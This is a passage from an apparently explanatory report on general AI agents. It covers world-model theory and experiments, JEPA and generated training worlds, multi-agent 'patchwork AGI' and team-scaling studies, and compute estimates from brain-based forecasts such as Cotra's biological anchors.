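$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the opening move, each push and each result all count as subgoals. With a δ of 0.2, the formula guarantees an estimate for the door within 16 percentage points at depth 21, 8 points at depth 81 and 1.6 points at depth 2,001. The model therefore has to become more accurate as the tasks get longer, and quadrupling the length roughly halves the permitted error. This is true even of bad agents, so one that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 2,001 must still contain an estimate within 5 points.

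The proof doesn't cover an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent has to pick the best action, but it can do so without estimating how likely each result is. The model can also be badly wrong about rare events. For an event with a 0.1% chance of happening, the permitted error at depth 21 is 1.1 percentage points, or eleven times the true probability.

Real agents tend to be good at some long goals and very bad at others, which violates the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues tested this case with agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still extract a model with a low average error. The error fell with depth at about the rate the formula predicts.

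### What the proof leaves open

A sceptic could say that the proof assumes its conclusion. Asking an agent to choose between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" is close to asking it for the probability, so any agent that chooses well must contain that information in some form. I think this objection mostly shows how little the word "model" means here, though ordinary planning does involve similar choices.

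A maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer has to weigh how likely each plan is to work. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the agent consults it when planning.

Most real work also involves facts the agent can't see, such as what a customer is thinking. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random, if δ is below 0.5. But the goals in his proof are about the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. He points out that if the goals are about what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. His proof also gives the agent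 unlimited time, and he warns that the result might fail if speed mattered, as it does in an office job with deadlines.

The demand for competence at every goal is also a difficulty. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no imperfect agent that chooses only by its goal and the current state can keep its δ below a fixed level at all depths, because small shortfalls compound. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, which makes sense for a task such as shopping that depends on logging in. Their procedure needs the true probability to check against, so it suits a test environment better than an unfamiliar one.

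Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this favours designs with an explicit world model. The first conclusion follows only if "model-free" means that the finished agent has no world model. The proof applies to any agent, however its developers trained it, so a language model that became general enough would have acquired a world model. The proof does show that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, so no training method can avoid that difficulty. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect that the agent will have to keep learning as it works.

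### Good directions from a bad map

Experiments are needed to find out whether current training produces world models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, with the city represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a line of text giving the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "NW". The networks learned to predict the next direction without being given a map.

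The networks seemed to learn the city well. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it hadn't seen together. The team then imposed detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. The table shows how often the whole route remained valid.

| Share of turns replaced at random | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
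|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The team also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map for the network trained on random wandering had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

Producing legal next moves is a weak test of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high, where a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. They preferred to check whether a network treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% on this test, and the one trained on random routes scored 50%. GPT-4 solved all their seating puzzles but scored 21% on a similar test of whether it treated different sets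 of clues as equivalent when they left the same seating plans possible.

### A second look inside the taxi networks

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same taxi networks and found that the one trained on random wandering had learned a world model. The earlier results had led many people to conclude that networks of this kind don't. From that network's activity, they could read off the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict, 89% of the time, which intersection a given move would lead to.

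They then tested whether the network uses this map. While it was processing a route, they subtracted the pattern of activity for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would have been right from the false position, which it never did without the edit. A separate pattern represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant places.

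The errors occur because the network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns. When its signal for the taxi's true position gets weak, the pattern for a different intersection can become the strongest, and the network then chooses a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which the training data almost never included. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under severe detours rose from 63% to 72%.

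Vafa and colleagues were still right about the networks trained on efficient routes. In the shortest-route network, the same method could read only 13% of intersections reliably. Variety in the training data seems to matter most. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a network trained on slightly varied shortest routes had as many weights as the random-wandering one but reached only 17%. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games broke down as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games was barely affected.

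This may be relevant to language models, because human writing is more like the efficient routes. People publish the finished proof and the working program, and leave out most of their mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own mistakes and recovers from them, so this training might improve its world model as well as its reasoning. Neither taxi study tested that, and neither tested a leading model of 2026. The best indirect evidence is GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It is hard to see how a system could match human efficiency there without predicting what its actions will do. But the games are small and tidy, so this shows that a current agent can build a model of a simple world, and is little evidence that it could do the same for a hospital or a market.

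### Predicting the gist

LeCun wants to train for a world model directly, using a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A generative model predicts raw data, such as words or pixels. As Transformer explains, a JEPA compresses the data into a more abstract form and predicts that instead, which lets it drop unnecessary detail. In a video of a car passing a tree, a pixel predictor has to predict how every leaf moves, while a JEPA can leave out the leaves and track the car.

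For video, training works roughly like this:

1. Hide part of a clip.
2. An encoder network turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called a representation.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into representations, including those for the hidden part.
4. A predictor network estimates the representation of the hidden part from that of the visible part.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimate and the real representation.

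If both encoders gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictions would be perfect but useless. Meta's video versions prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first and never training that copy directly.

To control a robot, the predictor must also predict the effect of each action. Meta first trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. It then trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of video from robot arms, along with data on the arms' movements. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

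Meta reported that robot arms in labs the system had never seen picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. Planning each movement took 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that predicts video frames. The difference in speed is good evidence that abstract prediction is efficient. The results are weaker evidence that the system can plan, because for picking and placing, people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final goal, and the system worked out only how to move from one to the next.

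According to Transformer, LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to build world models that could simulate cause and effect beyond the physical world, so that an agent could break a goal like launching a product in a new market into smaller steps. For now, planning with learned world models is limited to fairly short, specific tasks. A robot can compare a photograph of its goal, such as a cup on a shelf, with what its camera sees, but it is unclear what would replace the photograph when the goal is a successful product launch.

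### Practising in generated worlds

Other developers predict pixels because they want simulated worlds where agents can practise. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user or an agent can explore. It generates 24 frames per second and keeps the world consistent for a few minutes.

A JEPA is part of the agent and helps it choose actions. A generated environment replaces the world and sends the agent images, so an agent of any design can train in one. Generated environments could also ease the shortage of what Dwarkesh calls grindable tasks, since a developer can restart the same scene thousands of times at little risk.

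An agent trained in a generated world may learn the generator's mistakes. If a door opens on 90% of pushes in a generated building but only 70% in the real one, the agent will learn to rely on it too much. Nor can an agent practise a job that takes days in a world that stays consistent for only a few minutes.

DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned a world model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised only inside that model. In the real game it mined a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No agent had done this before without practising in the game itself. It succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, so the model was good enough to make such a long task possible but far from reliable.

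### How much experience, and does it take a body?

World-model research is partly an attempt to make machines learn from less experience. The usual comparison is with a teenager learning to drive, whose 50 hours of practice come to about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo has driven about 130,000 times that distance on real roads. This ratio overstates how much more experience Waymo needed, because much of the distance comes from carrying passengers after the system could already drive, but it also understates it by leaving out simulated miles.

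The comparison also ignores what the teenager learned earlier. By 16, a person has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours watching things move, fall and collide. V-JEPA 2's million hours of video are about eleven times that, and its 62 hours of robot data are close to the 50 hours of driving practice. Counting those earlier years makes the gap in experience much smaller, but the results still differ greatly, since the teenager can drive and the robot sometimes drops the cup. People may also start with useful biases from evolution. For example, newborns a few minutes old prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face.

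Some researchers go further and hold that intelligence requires a body. Their best argument is that observation alone can't always separate cause from coincidence. A barometer falls before a storm, but only someone who has tampered with a barometer knows that its fall doesn't cause the rain. The psychologist James J. Gibson argued more broadly that we see in order to move and move in order to see. V-JEPA 2 fits this argument, because after training on a million hours of video it still needed examples of actions before it could control a robot arm.

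This shows that an agent needs to act, or at least to learn from records of others acting, but not that it needs a body. A coding agent experiments too when it changes a line, runs the program and sees what breaks. People born with severe physical disabilities learn to reason well about the world. Morris and colleagues define general ability by non-physical tasks, so a system could meet their definition without a body.

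LeCun argues that text carries too little information for an agent to learn its world model mostly from language. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. But quantity is a poor measure, because one moment of sight is nearly the same as the next, while people write down mainly what they think is worth knowing. The taxi experiments support the case for language surprisingly well, since a network that had seen only strings of compass directions built a usable map of Manhattan.

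But it managed this only with 91 million routes that wandered all over the city. Human writing covers law, software and history about as thoroughly as those routes covered the city, but it barely describes how a sticking door feels. For much the same reason, Gato's text training didn't help it balance a pole. A language model's picture of the world will therefore probably be good enough for a lot of office work well before it is good enough for work in a kitchen.

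## Could many specialised agents together form a general system?

If "general" describes a whole system and not just the model inside it, a general system might consist of many agents, none of them general. For example, an office agent that can't cook could pass that task to a kitchen robot that can't write an email.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, made the best-known case that specialised systems could together be general in a 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services. He expected very advanced abilities to come from many AI services with bounded tasks, rather than from one agent that does everything. A service for translation or chip design, for example, would have no goals beyond its job. The services would include building new services, so the system could take on an unfamiliar kind of work even if none of its existing parts could.

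In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a general system made up of specialised agents "patchwork AGI". In their example, an orchestrator (an agent that divides up and assigns work) receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to analyse the trends with code, then combines the results. They expect such networks to grow because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and companies will keep buying cheaper specialists. They consider a network a patchwork AGI once it routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of cognitive work.

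Li and colleagues argued instead that one agent should combine the abilities of the specialists. They conceded that this is difficult, because training a model for factual efficiency often conflicts with training it for empathy.

### From no free lunch to a team of specialists

That conflict is central to a theoretical argument for networks. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare one large learner with a set of specialists and conclude that the specialists learn far more efficiently.

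Liao and colleagues start with the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next digit. As many possible sequences continue with 0 as with 1, so every rule for guessing does equally well on average. A rule can only do better if some patterns are more common than others. The researchers therefore assume that real work consists of separate tasks, each much simpler than the whole.

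Next comes what they call the Average Trap. A model trained on every task settles on weights that are a compromise between them. With a single weight θ, the extra loss is roughly:

$$\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, h_k\, (\theta - \theta_k)^2$$

Here α_k is task k's share of the work, θ_k is the best weight for that task, and h_k is how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from θ_k. Suppose drafting contracts works best with a weight of 0 and consoling customers works best with a weight of 10. If the tasks are equally common and equally sensitive, training settles on 5, which suits neither task. If drafting contracts is four times as sensitive, training settles on 2.

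A router avoids the compromise by sending each request to a specialist. Liao and colleagues compare how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, N, rises. Ignoring constants, the errors are:

$$\text{one learner: } N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad K \text{ specialists: } K\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{-1/d}$$

D is the number of independent ways the inputs can vary across all the tasks, and d is the number for a single task. For five tasks that each vary in two ways, D is 10 and d is 2. To halve the error, the single learner needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, while the specialists need only four times as much. With a million examples, the single learner's error is about 0.25 and the specialists' is about 0.01.

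Routers also make mistakes. When the router is a neural network trained on a fixed amount of data, quadrupling the number of specialists doubles the rate of misrouted requests. Liao and colleagues infer that some intermediate number of specialists is best. But both terms of their formula rise with the number of specialists, so as written it gives one as the best number. The best number would be larger only if splitting the work more finely also made each task simpler, which the formula leaves out.

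### What the argument takes for granted

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour teams. A router and its specialists are together one learning method, so the theorem applies to them too.

The Average Trap is a real problem, but mainly for models that are too small. Gato, for example, did worse at Atari than a network of the same size trained only on those games. A larger network can respond differently to a contract and a complaint because the inputs differ. In the routing step, Liao and colleagues themselves assume that models are big enough to fit all their training data. Such a model has at least one setting of its weights that works for every task in the data, so it doesn't have to compromise between tasks.

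The comparison of errors also unfairly favours the specialists. They are given a perfect division of the world into simple tasks, while the single learner has to search the whole space with no information that such a division exists. But a program could answer each request by finding the most similar example in its memory. When asked about a contract, it would find other contracts, so it would need about as little data as the specialists and no router.

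Some large models already have routing built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues accept that this is the routing case of their theory. The theory therefore supports building one model this way at least as well as it supports using many agents.

Their main result also assumes that tasks barely overlap. In an appendix, they find that the advantage shrinks steadily as overlap increases and disappears when the tasks overlap completely. Most office tasks overlap a lot. For example, drafting a contract and consoling a customer who wants a refund both take fluent language, some arithmetic and a sense of what the other side will accept.

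The assumption that routing is easy is the hardest to defend. An orchestrator can assign "translate this letter" to the translator by simple classification. But to "find out why our best customers are leaving", it has to decide what the sub-questions are, judge which specialists to trust and notice when their reports conflict. An agent that could do this for any unfamiliar job would have most of what people mean by general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could appear suddenly when someone introduces a smarter orchestrator, which would mean that a capable orchestrator was what the network had lacked.

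They also think a network might work without an orchestrator, with agents finding and hiring each other. Human economies work roughly like this, and nobody in them understands the whole. But a market of narrow agents would lack the people who, in a human economy, can learn a new trade or notice that a job makes no sense.

### Ten steps in a row

Liao and colleagues then discuss networks in which agents depend on each other's output. Errors compound along such a chain, as they do when one agent works through a long job. If ten agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

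If a checker is added that catches half of all errors, and the agent fixes every error caught, each step is right 97.5% of the time.

| Arrangement | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|
| No checker | 60% |
| One checker at the end, with one fresh attempt at the whole job if it finds an error | 72% |
| One checker after every step | 78% |
| Two checkers after every step that miss the same errors | 78% |
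| Two checkers after every step that miss errors independently | 88% |

Checking early is better because it can catch a mistake in step two before it spoils the next eight steps. The last two rows matter more for teams of AI agents, which are often copies of one model and so tend to miss the same mistakes. The figures also hold only if the checker never rejects good work.

Liao and colleagues give similar advice. Their paper has no experiments, but it calculates how a small error changes as it passes from one agent to the next. After ten steps, the error is about six times as large if every step enlarges it by 20%, and about a tenth of its original size if every step shrinks it by 20%. They recommend putting critics after long chains of work, and votes or checks before critical decisions.

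### Experiments with teams of agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to use up to 100 copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. The 12 long tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a browser flaw. Each agent had 12 hours, a program scored every submission, and only the best one counted. Agents worked either alone or in teams that shared a forum and had no manager.

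Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. On those four tasks, the single team did worse with 100 members than with 64. The forum may explain part of that drop, because its index showed only the newest and unread posts in teams that large. The researchers also ran each of the larger team sizes at most five times per task.

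A simple formula explains why medium-sized teams won. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts averages:

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

The expected best score from N attempts is the mean plus a_N standard deviations, where a_N is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it would need a mean of about 92 to match that. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win.

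Sharing discoveries raised the average, but it also made agents copy each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying is efficient when the team is one of ten working separately, but in a single team of 100 it can leave everyone working on the same idea.

Teams did worse on a groundwater task when a manager agent assigned the work and the other agents could communicate only through it. The best of ten such teams scored 68.4, below the 76.5 average for teams with a forum. Workers had to wait for the manager, and their findings were slow to reach the others.

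A lead agent can still help when a job has to be divided into parts. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 working programs that they could run but not read, and asked them to write programs that behaved the same way. A lead with four or five workers beat a lone agent but cost three to seven times as much. The gains were largest on easy tasks. Adding workers to explore the program and plan kept helping as the team grew, but adding coders or checkers stopped helping beyond four. Extra checkers found little new, which would be expected if checkers tend to miss the same problems.

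The same study comes closest to testing a capable coordinator with weaker specialists. Samway and colleagues kept GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and replaced the workers with Luna, a much cheaper model. The Luna agents were useful for gathering information, but Sol had to do the difficult work. When Luna agents only explored and planned, the team kept 47.5% of the gain from an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the added cost. The team did worse than Sol alone when Luna agents wrote the code, and they made almost no difference when they checked it.

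These experiments are weak evidence for patchwork AGI, because even Luna is a cheaper general-purpose model rather than a narrow agent. But they do show that organisation matters a good deal. *AutoSwarm* (2026) also shows this, reporting that a system for assigning and reviewing work raised the success rate on long command-line jobs by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models.

### Do more agents add ability or only speed?

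In an October 2026 review, Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed. He finds that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest results from larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse.

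Other results mostly fit this pattern. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came between one agent and ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up given more time. In a physics search described in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents reached best scores of 7.1, 10.6 and 10.8 on one problem, and 16.3, 15.6 and 16.1 on another. The swarms outperformed isolated agents, but most of the benefit came from the first few members.

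The most impressive case on the other side is OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. But Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and credited the underlying model. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive.

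Speed on that scale is still valuable. According to Understanding AI, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that n copies of GPT-5.6 Sol work about as fast as n^λ perfectly efficient ones, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. If that also held for OpenAI's unreleased model, 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed one to six years to do the same work. No agent has shown that it can stay on task for that long, so in practice a single agent might not have been able to do what the swarm did.

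There is also direct evidence that extra time doesn't fully replace extra agents. On the machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling a lone agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by only 0.7 points. Adding a second agent for six hours instead, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that only a team could finish, even though the lone agents had plenty of time.

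Naam's claim about hard problems is too broad. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, teams helped most where lone agents rarely succeeded. On the proof task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55. A computer can check each part of a formal proof, so teammates can safely build on one another's work, which probably explains much of the gain. Naam has better reason to doubt forecasts that assume millions of agents would be proportionally more inventive, since none of these experiments comes close to testing that assumption.

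Returns could also improve as developers train agents to work together. Brown said earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. *s³* (2026) describes agents trained together with a shared team reward. They learned to divide up a search, and they outperformed the best of the same number of agents working alone. The approach still worked in groups larger than those used in training.

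### When no member has the ability

The best case for patchwork AGI is a group in which one agent has an ability the others lack. Coordination can then make that ability available to all of them, provided the others know when to ask for it.

Coordination can also make a rare success much more likely. If an agent solves a problem in 1% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent agents will solve it. But the group still has to identify the right answer. A program can do this for code and proofs, but there is no easy way to do it for a business strategy. Voting won't help if most of the agents make the same mistake, such as believing a supplier's bluff.

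Some of a single agent's limits are only a matter of capacity. It cannot fit a huge archive into its input, but a hundred agents can each read a hundredth and share summaries. This works if the summaries include the important facts, but not if the answer depends on comparing details they left out.

Coordination helps much less when none of the agents has the ability a task requires. If a hundred agents can't build lasting skills from experience, sharing a forum will improve their notes but won't give them that ability. Drexler's system might get around this by training a new specialist whenever it met a new kind of work. The system as a whole would then learn continually, even though each agent stayed fixed. But some part of it would have to recognise what was missing, find suitable data and judge the result without anyone having prepared it for the task, and that is much of what the single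 general agent was supposed to do.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence. This route is easier to believe in than patchwork AGI, because the agents would already be general.

A group may have abilities that none of its parts has, just as a brain can do arithmetic though no neuron can. But evolution and learning shaped the brain as a whole, while most groups of agents consist of finished models that exchange messages. Training a whole group on a shared reward, as in *s³*, is closer to how a brain develops and might produce abilities that no member has. The further developers take that approach, the more the group will resemble a single large agent with many parts.

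## How much computing power would the transition take?

A team of a hundred agents takes about a hundred times as much computing power as one agent, and a larger model takes more to train and to run. Researchers measure computing power, or compute, in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. They measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip's speed by the FLOP it can perform per second.

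No one can say how much computing power a general agent needs until someone builds one. The human brain is the only thing known to do what such an agent would do, so the early estimates started with the brain.

### How fast is a brain?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses four methods to estimate the answer and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith worked at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

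Carlsmith relies most on a method that counts signals in the brain. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate each signal, it has to run at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because the retina is unlike the rest of the brain.

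Physics also suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith only briefly discusses his last method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

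He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. In 2020, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them could already reach the lower figure.

Computing power alone wouldn't let a machine do what a brain does. Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and enough memory to keep the chips busy. Training the software also takes far more compute than running it. One image-recognition network in his report uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

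### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" with the algorithms of 2020. She defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, so it differs somewhat from AGI.

She made six estimates, each anchored to something in biology. Three of them use the same formula:

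$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times N$$

F is the compute the model uses to process what a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because she expected artificial designs to be less efficient than the brain. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for running a business. N is the number of such stretches the model needs, which she estimated from its size, about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights.

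Cotra's results imply that N is about 3 × 10¹³. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon of a year multiplies this by a million. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

The weights in the table, taken from Epoch AI's guide to her report, show how much confidence she placed in each anchor.

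| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes a multiple of what one brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | A network has as few weights as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
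| Long horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more than evolution did | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor is the product of about 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²¹ animals alive at any time, and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, roughly the speed of a tiny worm's nervous system.

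The genome anchor rests on the idea that evolution searched for short recipes that grow into large brains, and that engineers might do the same. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted this anchor because a mouse genome is about the same size. She calculated that if genome size determined the cost, about $2 million would have been enough in 2020 to train a network that learns new video games as well as a person does, but nobody had managed to train one.

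### GPT-4 and the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to test. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much. But GPT-4 scored only 27% on the human profile of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Cotra started from 10²⁴ and multiplied it by about a thousand, partly because models learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. She then raised the median to 10²⁸ by ruling out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since someone would presumably have built transformative AI with them if they were enough. GPT-4 therefore used more compute than her starting figure but much less than her final estimate.

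One explanation for GPT-4's weaknesses is that the computation a human brain does in a lifetime underestimates the training needed, because evolution had already done much of the brain's training. Another is that current algorithms learn less from each FLOP than the brain does. These explanations are hard to separate, because a brain shaped by evolution starts with a better way of learning. Under either one, more compute or better algorithms should overcome the weaknesses.

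Compute may never have been the only constraint. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not store new memories because their weights were fixed after training, so a shortage of compute is a poor explanation for that limitation.

The test also depends on the accuracy of Carlsmith's estimate. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of his preferred range, a lifetime of computation comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, five times what GPT-4's training used.

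### What the forecasts got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compares the forecast with what happened, using a 2025 review in which John Crox checked Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model against newer data. The important quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than 200 times as much effective compute as they forecast.

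Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year but which became about 3 times as efficient each year. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on that task directly. She had also warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

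Alexander concludes that the method was good but one bad number ruined the forecast. With Crox's corrections, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, while Cotra's original median was about 2050. Cotra had already moved her forecast to an earlier date in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), partly because she set a lower bar for "transformative" and partly because training on short tasks looked more promising.

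This vindicates only the half of the method that concerns the growth of compute, which anyone can check each year. How much compute a general agent needs can't be checked until one exists. Alexander's evidence for the anchors is only his impression that they fit how far AI has come and how far it has left to go.

The anchors also have a weakness that most reviewers missed. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that Cotra estimated how far machines lag behind the brain by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain little information about the algorithms of 2020. This makes the starting date for algorithmic progress somewhat arbitrary. Counting that progress from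 2012 instead, at a threefold improvement a year, would cut the compute required by a factor of about 6,600.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also pointed out that Cotra treated the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve as single numbers instead of ranges, which made her forecast look more certain than it was.

Forecasters have since started to base their estimates on measurements of actual models instead of on the brain. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute required for an automated programmer from METR's time horizons. This ties the estimate to evidence that improves every few months. But the weaknesses of METR's tasks also affect the estimate, and forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon is long enough.

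### Where the largest models stand

Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4 and one of the largest public estimates of training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the compute behind their leading models, so there is no reliable public figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

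Compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Genewein and colleagues put growth in compute for the largest training runs of the past decade at fourfold a year. This combines a yearly gain of about 1.5 times in computation per dollar with spending that grows about 2.5 times a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that found threefold gains a year and one that found sixfold gains.

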